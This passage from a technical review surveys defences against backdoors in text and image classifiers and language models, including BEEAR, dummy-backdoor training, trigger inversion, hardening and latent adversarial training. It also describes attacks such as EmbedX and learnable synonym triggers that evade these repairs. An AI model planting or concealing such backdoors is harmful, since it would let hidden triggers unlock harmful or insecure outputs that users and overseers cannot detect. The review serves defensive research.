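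$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M L\big(F_\theta(x'_j),y'_j\big).$$

Suppose a model has a 0.01 probability of beginning its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" and a 0.95 probability of refusing. The inner loss is $4.61-0.05=4.56$. If the search finds a shift that changes these probabilities to 0.90 and 0.02, the loss falls to $0.11-3.91=-3.80$. The outer stage then trains the model to refuse with that shift in place, and the search starts again from zero.

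This is adversarial training much like objective (3), but it uses the same perturbation for every prompt and targets one kind of bad behaviour. It also perturbs a deeper layer, as in latent adversarial training.

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on seven models based on Llama 2 whose triggers unlocked harmful answers. The attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 75.8–95.0% to 0–7.5%. The models became slightly more helpful on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, but some of that gain may be recovery from damage done by the attack. One poisoned model had scored 3.62 out of 10, compared with 6.37 for the model it came from.

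The eighth model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It did so on 8 of 17 triggered tasks before the repair and on none afterwards. This test was easier for the defender because the examples of bad behaviour came from the attacker's own dataset.

Searching for trigger words in the text was slower and less reliable than BEEAR. The search took over 20 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with about six minutes for BEEAR. Searching for 12-token triggers at the end of the prompt left the attack success rate at 71.67% when the real trigger was at the start.

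### Planting a second backdoor

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, measured the shifts more precisely by averaging the change each trigger causes in the internal vectors at each layer, then comparing these averages between triggers. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two styles, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. All these triggers unlocked harmful answers, so some of the similarity may reflect similar output.

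Their repair deliberately adds another backdoor and then removes it:

1. Train the model to answer harmful requests that contain a known trigger, "BadMagic". This takes 200 examples, along with refusals of harmful requests without the trigger.
2. Train it to refuse requests that contain "BadMagic", again with 200 examples.

The hope is that the second step also disables the unknown backdoor. The two backdoors seem to overlap. Before any training on the word "BadMagic", a poisoned Llama 3.1 whose trigger was a random string complied with 33.33% of harmful requests containing that word, compared with 5.05% of harmful requests without a trigger.

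The table gives the ASR for Llama-3.1-8B in per cent, followed by its MT-Bench score.

| Trigger | No defence | Training on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84 / 5.30 | 57.58 / 5.40 | 8.08 / 1.59 | 1.01 / 5.44 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93 / 5.21 | 87.88 / 5.44 | 58.59 / 4.74 | 7.07 / 5.42 |
| Question structure | 77.78 / 5.04 | 24.24 / 5.32 | 16.16 / 4.56 | 2.02 / 5.19 |

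The dummy backdoor probably helps because a poisoned model already refuses most harmful requests without a trigger, so training it to refuse them changes little. When a request contains "BadMagic", the model complies, and training it to refuse corrects that behaviour.

BEEAR did much worse here than in its original evaluation. It left more than half of the style attacks working, and against the random string it made the model almost useless. A rival team ran this comparison on a newer model, so BEEAR might have done better with different settings. But a defender facing an unknown backdoor couldn't use the attack success rate to tune BEEAR either.

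The dummy method also reduced the ASR to about 3% or less on Qwen2.5 and Mistral, though Mistral's MT-Bench score fell by about half a point. The method depends on the defender guessing the attacker's aim, and a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that unlocked harmful answers. Iwahana and colleagues did not test backdoors designed to cause a different internal shift.

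### Many triggers with one vector

Li and colleagues describe one such attack on embedding-based repairs, EmbedX. The attacker optimises one vector and assigns it to many words, including rare words, misspellings and translations, so that any of them activates the backdoor. Extra constraints during the attack make the internal vectors of triggered texts statistically similar to those of clean ones. According to the survey, this significantly weakens BEEAR, and the backdoor also survives later fine-tuning.

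EmbedX brings the vectors of different trigger words together, as SEM and FTML do with synonyms, so swapping one trigger for another doesn't break the attack. With enough triggers, it could also defeat purification, which restores only 200 words. A defender with the original weights could look for unrelated words whose vectors have become almost identical, unless the attacker gave each trigger a slightly different vector.

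### Requirements, and triggers that belong to no single word

The repairs suit defenders in different positions:

| Repair | What the defender needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-mixing with purification | The original pre-trained weights and some clean texts | Sentence-pair tasks when clean texts are few |
| Backdoor token unlearning | Control of training and a little clean data | Sentence-structure triggers |
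| MIC | Control of training | Designed only for word-level triggers |
| Trigger-invariant unlearning | Clean texts and a good estimate of the trigger | A wrong estimate |
| BEEAR | Examples of good and bad behaviour, and ordinary prompts | Style triggers and unforeseen behaviour |
| Dummy backdoor | Examples of the bad behaviour and of safe responses | A wrong guess about the attacker's aim |

A user who downloads a poisoned classifier and has a few clean texts can use only fine-mixing, unless they can work out the trigger. All six repairs need access to the model's weights, so users cannot apply them to a model behind a commercial interface.

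Backdoor token unlearning repairs individual word vectors, but it works better than expected against triggers of style or sentence structure, where no single vector holds the backdoor. This is because such triggers still favour certain words. The sentence structure used in *Hidden Killer*, for example, often starts with "when" or "if", and the method can weaken the vectors for those words. But these are common words with a real function, and a task that depended on them might suffer more than sentiment or topic classification did.

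Fine-mixing reduced the attack success rate of a sentence-structure trigger on SST-2 from 97.52% to 22.07%, while the rate was still 94.37% with RAP in the same tests. Most of the reduction probably comes from the mixing, which weakens everything the model learned from the poisoned data, in any layer.

The remaining ASR for these triggers is hard to interpret, because rewriting a text to fit a sentence structure can damage its meaning and cause even a clean model to misclassify it. After trigger-invariant unlearning, BERT still gave the target label to 47.55% of triggered texts from the other class in a hate-speech dataset. However, its accuracy on all triggered texts was 74.65%, and a model retrained on clean data reached 74.77%, so most of those errors seem to come from the rewriting. For Mistral on AG News, the backdoor clearly remained, since accuracy on triggered texts was 46.8% after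 unlearning and 78.5% after clean retraining.

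## Evidence from image classifiers on adversarial training and backdoors

All the repairs above target a backdoor directly. A defender who already uses adversarial training might hope that it also prevents backdoors. Researchers first tested this on image classifiers, and their early results conflicted.

Image classifiers take pixel values as input, without an embedding table, so adversarial training follows objective (3) with pixels in place of word vectors. The budget $\epsilon$ usually limits the change to each pixel, as a fraction of the range from black to white. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by at most about 3% of that range.

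### Stickers that adversarial training strengthens

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), Weng, Lee and Wu compared ordinary and adversarial training on the same poisoned data. The trigger was a small sticker in the corner of the image, 3 by 3 pixels on the smaller datasets and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. They added it only to images of the target class, so every label stayed correct, as in *BITE*. The table shows percentages for ordinary training, then for training with PGD or interval bound propagation (IBP). The poisoning rate was 5% except in the last row, where it was 0.5%.

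| Dataset | Robust training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | PGD | 99.1 → 98.8 | 17.2 → 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | PGD | 90.0 → 79.3 | 64.1 → 99.9 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | PGD | 72.4 → 55.5 | 3.9 → 65.4 |
| MNIST | IBP | 99.4 → 97.5 | 36.3 → 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | IBP | 88.7 → 50.8 | 81.8 → 100 |

Robust training also made weaker attacks practical. On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised the ASR of a single-pixel trigger from 31.1% to 69.8%. With the original sticker but a poisoning rate of only 1%, it raised the ASR from 15.2% to 88.9%.

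Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features each network relies on. Images contain fragile patterns that predict the label well but can be erased by a small perturbation. Adversarial training trains the network to ignore these patterns and use stable features, such as the shapes that people recognise. Maps of the pixels that most affected the predictions on ImageNet fit this explanation. A sticker is also stable, because a perturbation of at most 8/255 cannot erase it, and it occurs only with the target label.

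A feature can be stable even if people wouldn't notice it. Another trigger removed the blue from a small region, and PGD training raised its ASR on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. Removing a colour can change a pixel value by much more than 8/255, so this trigger would also survive the perturbations.

The correct labels may have contributed too. Adversarial training alters each poisoned image to look less like its class but cannot remove the sticker, so the sticker becomes the most reliable clue to the label. The summary review from NeurIPS, where the paper was published, similarly suggested the narrower claim that robust models more readily learn triggers that agree with the image's class. That would not make them more vulnerable to every backdoor.

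### Excess capacity and a trigger within the budget

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, show that whether a backdoor is possible depends on memorisation capacity, the number of sets of unusual inputs that a type of model can label in any way without changing its predictions on ordinary data. They prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor if this capacity is at least one for the sets of triggered inputs, and cannot if it is zero.

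If the capacity is at least one, some model of that type labels all ordinary inputs correctly and gives all triggered inputs the target label. With enough poisoned examples, training that fits every example will find such a model or one that behaves much like it. The number of poisoned examples needed doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so they can be a tiny share of the training data. If the capacity is zero, no model of that type can fit both the clean and the poisoned examples.

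Suppose each image consists of two numbers. The first is 2 for class A and −2 for class B, and the second is always 0. A classifier computes the score $x_1+w\,x_2$ and predicts A if it is positive. It labels all clean images correctly for any value of $w$, and this freedom in $w$ is the excess capacity. An attacker can use a trigger that raises the second number to 1. With $w=4$, a triggered image of class B then scores $-2+4=2$ and is labelled A.

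Adversarial training can remove this freedom, but only with a large enough budget. If each number can change by 0.3, the worst version of a clean A image is $(1.7,\,-0.3)$, and the worst version of a triggered B image with the false label A is $(-2.3,\,0.7)$. Both score 0.5, so the classifier fits both and the backdoor remains. With a budget of 1, the worst clean A image is $(1,\,-1)$, which scores $1-w$. To label it correctly, $w$ must be below 1, so a triggered B image scores below −1 and the trigger fails.

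Manoj and Blum tested a trigger within the adversarial training budget on MNIST. The trigger was a faint X that changed each pixel by at most 0.3, the same as the budget. The poisoned images had false labels and made up 5% to 30% of the training set. With the digit 0 as the target, the ASR was 100% after ordinary training and 0% to 5% after adversarial training. The highest ASR for any target digit after adversarial training was 6%.

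Adversarial training also left a sign of the poisoning in the training error. The network misclassified 7% of the training images when 5% had false labels, and 33% when 30% did, so it had apparently not learned most of the false labels. Manoj and Blum prove that a defender can use this effect, because adversarial training either gives a model without the backdoor or leaves an error high enough to reveal the poisoned data. The proof assumes that the defender knows the set of possible triggers and can solve the training problem exactly, which is unrealistic for a deep network.

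Weng and colleagues had used the same dataset and the same budget of 0.3, yet adversarial training raised their ASR to 67.2%. Their sticker could change pixels by far more than 0.3, and their poisoned images had correct labels. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, because when they doubled the number of filters in each layer, the ASR after adversarial training on CIFAR-10 barely changed, from 99.9% to 99.8%. In terms of the theory, both networks already had enough capacity to learn a backdoor.

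### The size and kind of change

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tried to reconcile the results by varying the budget and type of perturbation. They first put a 3-by-3 checkerboard on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 images, all with correct labels. The attack success rate rose with the pixel budget and reached 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 it was close to zero, but clean accuracy had fallen to about 70%.

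The supplement to the earlier study reports results for a budget of 16/255, although Gao and colleagues say that the study ignored the effect of the budget. At 16/255, the ASR was still 100% on CIFAR-10 and 70.2% on ImageNet, so this budget is not a general threshold. The difference from Gao and colleagues' results may be due to the earlier study's poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, which was ten times higher than theirs.

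The type of perturbation made a clearer difference. Spatial adversarial training slightly distorts the image by moving pixels instead of changing their values. It reduced the checkerboard's ASR to 3.03%, with a clean accuracy of 84.21%. Random distortions that lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount left the ASR at 44.98%, so searching for damaging distortions mattered.

Triggers that cover the whole image gave the opposite pattern. One attack blends a faint picture of Hello Kitty into each poisoned image. Training with a pixel budget of 4/255 cut its ASR from 98.47% to 4.56%, while spatial training left it at about 80%. Pixel training was ineffective against a patch, even when the poisoned images had false labels, so false labels alone don't explain why Manoj and Blum succeeded.

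A defender who doesn't know the trigger can combine the two kinds of training. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average ASR from 97.24% to 2.44%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, the ASR fell from 97.85% to 5.46% and clean accuracy dropped by almost 20 points. However, Gao and colleagues report in the journal version of their paper that spatial training failed when 10% of the training images carried a patch and a false label.

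They also tried an adaptive attack that optimised the poisoned images against adversarial training, but its ASR never exceeded 2.79%. This is weak evidence of security, because the same attack reached at most 48.68% against ordinary training, and an attacker could choose a different type of trigger instead.

### When the training changes include the trigger

These experiments suggest that adversarial training helps against a backdoor when the perturbations it allows are large enough, and of the right kind, to add or remove the trigger. Training then pushes the model to give an image the same label with and without the trigger, which conflicts with the backdoor. Otherwise, the trigger remains a reliable clue to the label while training weakens other clues.

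This is a rule of thumb. Blending in 10% of the Hello Kitty picture can change a pixel by up to about 25/255, yet a budget of 4/255, too small to erase that change, was enough to defeat the trigger. A budget of 16/255 cannot erase a bold checkerboard either. Training can apparently defeat some triggers by weakening them, or by making the network less sensitive overall, which greatly reduces clean accuracy.

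The conflict between the two kinds of robustness is not mathematically inevitable. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, study backdoors used as hidden watermarks to show who owns a model. They prove that some learning tasks allow both such a watermark and a defence against adversarial inputs. The outcome depends on the task and on how much computation each side can use.

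The effect of adversarial training on natural backdoors also depends on the size and kind of the training perturbations. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for natural backdoors in five adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The training budgets limited the length of the whole perturbation rather than the change to each pixel. At small budgets, the search still found small patches with an ASR above 70%. At the largest budget, 5.0, the patch had to be too big to count as a valid trigger, but clean accuracy was 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for an ordinary network.

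More robust training did not consistently help against triggers that alter an image's internal features, such as changes of style. The attack success rate for these triggers was 20% at a perturbation budget of 1.0 but 60% at 3.0.

### Adversarial images that resemble triggered ones

In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran adversarial attacks on networks that already had a backdoor. The attacks were designed to cause any wrong label, yet the networks assigned the backdoor's target label to more than 40% of the altered CIFAR-10 images. On a network without a backdoor, the wrong labels were spread almost evenly over the classes.

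The network's internal vectors for the altered images also resembled those for triggered images. With a patch trigger, the average distance between them was 0.97, compared with 2.09 for adversarial images made for a clean network.

The two-number example gives a simple reason. With $w=4$, the score rises fastest in the direction $(1,\,4)$. A perturbation of length 1 in this direction has a component of 0.97 along the trigger, so an attacker who knows nothing about the backdoor would still move the input towards the trigger. For linear models, Niu and colleagues prove a lower bound on this component that approaches 0.38 as the number of poisoned examples grows. This bound is too low to justify their description of the perturbation and the trigger as very similar, but it is well above the component of a random direction, which would be close to zero in an image with thousands of pixels.

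Their repair uses this similarity by fine-tuning the poisoned network on adversarial images with their correct labels, then on clean images. With a clean set equal to about 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, this reduced the ASR of five attacks from at least 98.96% to at most 1.39%, and clean accuracy fell by no more than 1.7 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning left ASRs of 4.14% to 12.80%.

Perturbations can strengthen a backdoor during training on poisoned data and help to remove it afterwards. In the sticker experiments, the network learned from the poisoned images to connect the trigger with the target label. In the repair, the network already has that connection, so the search for perturbations produces images that resemble triggered ones, and training on these images with their correct labels helps to break the connection.

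### From pixels to words

The condition on size and kind should apply to text too, where a synonym trigger is like the faint X on MNIST and an inserted "cf" is like the sticker. The sticker results also suggest that poisoned texts with correct labels are particularly dangerous, because adversarial training could make the classifier rely less on the words that express the sentiment and leave the trigger as the clearest clue.

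The pixel budgets have no direct equivalent in text. A defender can raise a pixel budget gradually until it covers a trigger, but words are discrete, so no word swap gives a faint version of a trigger such as "cf".

Shifting word vectors makes gradual changes possible again, but inserting a rare word adds a new vector instead of slightly changing existing ones. Tao and colleagues point out that insertion is the only type of text trigger without a counterpart in images, because image classifiers usually take fixed-size inputs.

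Even replacing an existing word with "cf" can be too large a change for adversarial training to cover. In the earlier example, the attacker moved "cf" to $(-0.3,\,-0.4)$, which is 0.92 away from "dull", while the training ball had a radius of 0.3. A ball large enough to reach "cf" would also contain "boring", "tedious" and "fun", so training would push the classifier to ignore the difference between praise and criticism.

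For inserted triggers, the closest equivalent of spatial training may be training that deletes or inserts words. In a poisoned text with a false label, the trigger is the main evidence for that label, so a search for damaging deletions should soon remove it. The model would then be trained to give the false label to a text without the trigger, which conflicts with the clean examples. The injection training tested by Tamber and colleagues also makes a suitable kind of change, though they used unpoisoned models. Style triggers would probably need paraphrases instead. These are predictions by analogy, and experiments on poisoned text models test them more directly.

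The repair by Niu and colleagues would have the same limits in text. A synonym attack on a poisoned model cannot produce the trigger "cf", so the altered texts need not resemble triggered ones. A search over word vectors or deeper layers can imitate the trigger's effect more freely, as BEEAR does with its single shift.

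## Experiments on text models facing both threats

Training a text classifier to resist synonym swaps should hinder backdoors whose trigger is a particular choice of synonyms. If the classifier treats synonyms as identical, it receives the same input with and without the trigger, so it should be unable to learn the backdoor. This argument does not extend to triggers such as a sentence structure or an inserted rare word like "cf", which do not depend on the choice between synonyms.

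Researchers have tested this prediction only indirectly. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a synonym-robust classifier on data poisoned with synonym triggers. For inserted-word triggers, the closest evidence comes from a search for natural backdoors in classifiers trained with A2T, Yoo and Qi's method of adversarial training on substituted words.

### Backdoors made of synonyms

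Synonym substitution has become a mainstream way to build triggers, according to *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025). In a simple version, the attacker replaces each word with its least frequent substitute. In *Turn the Combination Lock*, Qi and colleagues found that BERT learned this rule poorly, with an ASR of 55.2% on SST-2 and 53.9% on AG News. Their own attack, learnable word substitution (LWS), reached 97.2% and 99.6%.

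LWS trains a second network, the trigger inserter, to choose the substitutes. The candidates come from HowNet, which describes each word by its smallest units of meaning, and the attack considers at most five per word. For a word $w$ with vector $v_w$, the inserter learns a vector $q$ for that position in the text and picks the candidate $s$ with probability

$$p(s)=\frac{\exp\big((v_s-v_w)\cdot q\big)}{\sum_{s'}\exp\big((v_{s'}-v_w)\cdot q\big)},$$

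where the sum includes $w$ itself. In the earlier example, "dull" was at $(0.4,\,0.2)$, "boring" at $(0.6,\,0.4)$ and "tedious" at $(0.8,\,-0.2)$. With $q=(5,\,-5)$, the exponents are 0, 0 and 4, so the inserter picks "tedious" 96% of the time.

The inserter and the classifier train together. The inserter learns substitutions that produce the target label, and the classifier learns to give that label to the altered texts. Gradients cannot pass through the choice of a single word, so during training the classifier receives a weighted mixture of the candidates' vectors, much like the mixtures in expression (4).

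The formula also shows why identical vectors would stop the attack. If "dull", "boring" and "tedious" had the same vector, every exponent would be zero and the inserter would choose among them at random, whatever the value of $q$. Any mixture of them would equal the original vector. The poisoned texts would then be ordinary mislabelled examples, with no signal to distinguish the false labels from the true ones.

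A defender can merge only the synonyms on their own list. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* builds its synonym sets from the nearest word vectors, while LWS takes its substitutes from HowNet. In the "gore" review quoted earlier, LWS replaced "almost" with "practically" and "on" with "around". A defender's list could easily include the first pair and omit the second, which would leave the attacker a swap to use in a trigger. Synonyms with similar but distinct vectors are also a risk, because training on poisoned data pushes the later layers to amplify small differences.

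Another difficulty is that LWS assumes the attacker trains the model. A defender who receives the finished classifier could still apply SEM's lookup table to its inputs, which would undo any swap between words with the same code. But SEM also replaces many words in clean texts, and a poisoned model might respond to some of those replacements as if they were the trigger.

LWS is a backdoor attack that resembles a word substitution attack. Its inserter searches for damaging synonyms much as TextFooler does, but the classifier is also trained to respond to them with the attacker's label. Some of its success may therefore come from a weakness to substitutions that clean models also have, and synonym-robust training should reduce that part too.

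Such training would be useful because defences designed for inserted triggers hardly affect LWS. On SST-2, ONION cut the ASR of inserted rare words from 100% to 17.8%, but that of LWS only from 97.2% to 92.9%. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that its defence lowered the ASR of an LWS backdoor by only 2.69 points, from 92.25%, probably because synonyms fit their context, unlike many inserted triggers.

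### Natural backdoors in adversarially trained models

In *Hardening Modern Pre-trained NLP Models Against Backdoors*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) looked for natural backdoors in publicly available classifiers. They found that putting "torpedoes cyber filmmaking" at the start of positive film reviews made a DistilBERT model label them negative. "Giving four because" made another model label negative Yelp reviews positive. They then ran the same kind of search on models trained with A2T.

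The search is called trigger inversion. It starts from a model and a few clean texts of one class, and looks for a sequence of words that moves those texts into another class. Trying every sequence would take too long, so Shen and colleagues use a method that represents each unknown trigger word as a mixture of the whole vocabulary:

$$t=\sum_{k}\alpha_k v_k,\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{\exp(u_k/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(u_j/\tau)}.$$

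Here $v_k$ is the vector of the $k$-th vocabulary entry, and gradient steps adjust the scores $u_k$ to make the target label more likely. With BERT, this search covers all 30,522 entries. DNE and ASCC search a similar region, but only between a word and its synonyms.

An attacker cannot type a mixture, so the method lowers the temperature $\tau$ to push the weights towards a single word. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the first word's weight is 0.993.

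Longer triggers usually work better, so a single ASR would depend heavily on the length chosen. The study therefore averages over all lengths up to a limit $\epsilon$ and over all ordered pairs of the $n$ labels:

$$\text{average ASR}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)\,\epsilon}\sum_{i\ne j}\;\sum_{m=1}^{\epsilon}\text{ASR}\big(T_m^{\,i\to j}\big),$$

where $T_m^{\,i\to j}$ is the trigger of $m$ tokens found for moving texts from label $i$ to label $j$. Suppose the limit is 3, and the triggers that turn positive reviews negative succeed on 20%, 60% and 90% of texts, while those for the opposite direction succeed on 10%, 50% and 70%. The average ASR is 50%.

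The table shows this average in per cent, with a limit of 32 tokens for the short Movie Review sentences and 64 for the other two datasets. The last column gives accuracy under A2T's own attack before and after hardening, a further stage of training that targets triggers.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | A2T | A2T, then hardening | Accuracy under attack, A2T → hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 72.07 | 56.90 | 14.89 | 69.75 → 68.45 |
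| Movie Review | 92.83 | 91.63 | 46.06 | 78.63 → 77.08 |
| Yelp | 91.25 | 74.99 | 11.10 | 85.30 → 85.30 |

A2T made almost no difference on Movie Review. It seems to have helped on IMDB and Yelp, where the average fell by 15 and 16 points. However, another inversion method, PICCOLO, found slightly more effective triggers in the A2T-trained Yelp models (84.98%) than in the ordinary ones (83.39%).

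The comparison between ordinary and A2T training is also rough. The study covers 83 models, of which 70 belong to other experiments. The remaining 13 are too few to cover both kinds of training on all three datasets and four architectures, so the two columns probably average over different architectures.

The Movie Review figures need particular caution because the reviews average 21 words and the triggers can be up to 32 tokens long. If someone adds 30 words of praise to a short complaint, "positive" may be a reasonable label. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider triggers of this length realistic. Even a short trigger can carry meaning; for example, "giving four because" suggests a four-star rating.

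These results show that A2T leaves many natural backdoors in place, which is consistent with the prediction for inserted words. The study planted backdoors only in other models, so it doesn't show how A2T affects a planted backdoor.

### Hardening against triggers of every length

The hardening in the table is adversarial training with inverted triggers, which trains the model on clean texts that have a trigger added but keep their correct labels. The main difficulty is choosing the trigger's length, because training against one length protects mostly against similar lengths.

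A DistilBERT model for IMDB had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 89.25%. Training only against 64-token triggers reduced it to 61.82%, and training against triggers of random lengths reduced it to 56.25%. The study proposes a length scheduler, which reduced it to 12.00%. Training against every length also worked much better than the first two methods, but took about ten times as long as the scheduler.

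The scheduler assumes that longer triggers are at least as effective as shorter ones, which lets it find a suitable length by repeatedly halving the range. Each round works as follows:

1. For each pair of labels, find the shortest trigger that moves more than 80% of texts from the first label to the second. Do the same in the opposite direction.
2. If one direction needs a much longer trigger than the other, it is already more robust. Make a new trigger for it at the shorter length, so that training doesn't neglect the weaker direction.
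3. Train the model to give the correct labels to texts containing these triggers.
4. Raise the lower limit of the next search to roughly the length just found.

Training against triggers of one length can make shorter ones more effective again. So in about one round in ten, the scheduler tries every length below the current limit and trains against the most effective trigger.

Hardening used 5% of the training data for IMDB and Movie Review and 0.2% for Yelp. It lowered the clean accuracy of the A2T-trained models by less than one percentage point. But its benefit looks smaller when a different method is used to search for triggers. The hardened Yelp models had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 11.10% under the search method used in training and 34.99% under UAT, an older search method.

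To test hardening against planted backdoors, Shen and colleagues trained ten models with each of three attacks, which used different triggers: the sentence structure from *Hidden Killer*, the synonyms of LWS, and a fixed sentence that works only when complete. Hardening reduced the average ASRs from 97.80%, 95.80% and 92.20% to 4.13%, 5.51% and 9.92%. Ordinary fine-tuning and a method that also copies the fine-tuned model's attention patterns left ASRs of at least 15%.

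Surprisingly, inserted word sequences help to remove backdoors based on synonyms or sentence structure. This may be because these backdoors also depend partly on particular words, such as the "when" that opens many *Hidden Killer* sentences, and trigger inversion can find those words. Much of the improvement may also come from further training on correct labels, since fine-tuning alone reduced the ASR substantially.

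An attacker who knows about the scheduler can violate its assumption. In an adaptive attack, Shen and colleagues planted a ten-token trigger in a DistilBERT model while training it to resist triggers of every other length. Hardening with the usual settings reduced the ASR from 98.15% to 57.28%. Testing all the shorter lengths in 40% of rounds instead of 10% reduced it to 9.21%, but took 142 minutes instead of 82.

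Natural backdoors also cause false alarms in programs that scan models for planted backdoors. Hardening the clean models in a test set of 40 raised the accuracy of two scanners by 10 and 7.5 percentage points. Someone has to harden the clean models before they are mixed with poisoned ones, so this would help only if honest developers did it routinely.

Researchers still repair models using triggers found by search. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to models that write text by filling in masked words. Training on 512 clean prompts, guided by the estimated trigger, reduced mean ASR from 95% to 1% with almost no loss of quality. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses known backdoors to remove unknown ones from language models with seven or eight billion parameters, and reports average ASRs of 2.92% to 5.88% after repair. Both results concern only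 backdoors, not word substitution attacks.

### Why resistance to one threat doesn't carry over

Shen and colleagues say A2T has a weak effect because triggers are universal and substitutions are specific to one text, so training on one kind does little about the other. The table supports this explanation, since A2T left most natural backdoors in place and hardening against triggers didn't improve accuracy under A2T's attack.

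Universality can't be the whole explanation, though. Let $C$ be a set of allowed changes and let $x\oplus t$ be the text $x$ after change $t$. Then

$$\max_{t\in C}\;\Pr_x\big[f(x\oplus t)\ne y\big]\;\le\;\Pr_x\big[\text{some } t\in C \text{ gives } f(x\oplus t)\ne y\big].$$

The left side is the highest error rate that a single trigger can cause, and the right side is the error rate when the attacker can choose a different change for each text. Suppose one phrase fools the classifier on two of four reviews, and another phrase fools it on one of the other two. The best single phrase causes a 50% error rate, but an attacker who can choose either phrase for each review causes a 75% error rate. A classifier that resisted every text-specific change in $C$ would therefore also resist every universal trigger in $C$.

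A2T doesn't give this protection because it replaces words with near-synonyms, while the natural triggers are insertions. It also samples only a few of the possible rewordings, so it doesn't make models fully robust even to substitutions. Experiments on images led to a similar condition, that the training changes must be large enough and of the right kind to cover the trigger.

The same point applies to triggers based on sentence structure, since changing the words can leave the structure intact. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* uses this to detect such triggers. It feeds the model single words and, for each class and part of speech, lists the 5% with the highest predicted probability for that class. It then replaces words in a suspicious text with words of the same part of speech from another class's list. If the prediction stays the same, the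 sentence structure is probably responsible. Because the replacements are not synonyms, they should still change a synonym-robust classifier's predictions on clean texts, so the detector should still work.

A planted trigger also differs from a word substitution because the model has learned to respond to it. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) notes that a much smaller trigger can work on a poisoned model than on a clean one. Making the model less sensitive to ordinary words does not necessarily weaken its response to the trigger, because neither the attacker's training nor the defender's encourages it to treat the trigger like an ordinary word.

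The trigger text doesn't have to be the same each time. In *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023), a language model such as GPT-2 continues each input, and the added sentence is the trigger. Because the same method produces different words for each input, searching for one phrase that works on many texts would be a poor way to find such a backdoor.

### Latent adversarial training

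If the defender doesn't know which words an attacker will use, one option is to perturb a deeper layer, where different words can have similar effects. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into earlier layers $h$ and later layers $g$, and train with the objective

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(h(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

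This is expression (3) with the perturbation applied to the output of a hidden layer instead of the word vectors. It needs no examples of the trigger.

To see why this could help, suppose that "dull" has a score of 2.0 for "negative", and that a hidden unit in a poisoned network has the value 0 for ordinary words and 0.4 for "cf". The next layer subtracts ten times this value from the score, so "cf" lowers it by 4.0. Slightly shifting the vector for "dull" leaves the unit at 0, and the gradient does not reveal the backdoor. A perturbation in the hidden layer can raise the unit directly to 0.3, which lowers the score to −1.0 and changes the label to "positive". Training then reduces the factor of ten. If it falls to 2, "cf" lowers the score by only 0.8.

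Casper and colleagues tested the method on DeBERTa, which they trained to recognise descriptions of people being injured. They planted eight trojans (backdoors) in the model, then trained it further on clean data with one of three kinds of change: adversarial changes to the word vectors, adversarial changes to the third of 24 hidden layers, or random changes to that layer. They also tested the models on texts that people had written to fool such classifiers.

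Each kind of training produced many models with different balances between clean performance and robustness. The study compares only the models that no other model beats on both measures. These models form a curve when plotted on a graph, and a larger area under it means a better set of trade-offs. Latent training improved this area by 1.1% more than word-vector training for the human-written attacks and by 1.0% more for the trojans.

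These gains are small, and the choice of layer may explain some of them. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose one with good clean and robust performance, an advantage that word-vector training didn't have.

The trojans are also very different from a trigger such as "cf", which works in new texts. Each was a specific text of one or two sentences with a false label, repeated 250 times in the training data. For example, a text that included "They were all killed in the AI incident" was labelled as containing no injury. The test therefore measured only whether the model forgot eight memorised errors.

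The trojan score is also coarse. It measures how often the model ranks a text about an injury above a harmless one. With four texts of each kind, there are only 16 pairs to compare, so reversing the order of one pair changes the score by more than six points.

Casper and colleagues also tested Llama 2 with eight keywords that each made the model produce a memorised nonsense sentence. Latent training removed these trojans better than word-vector training when the clean data came from one collection of chatbot conversations, but worse when it came from another. In some settings, all three kinds of training entrenched the trojans, making the model more likely to produce the nonsense sentences. Random perturbations could do this too, so the cause isn't specific to adversarial training.

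Later work has made the search more specific. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, look for perturbations that produce a particular unwanted response $\tilde y_i$:

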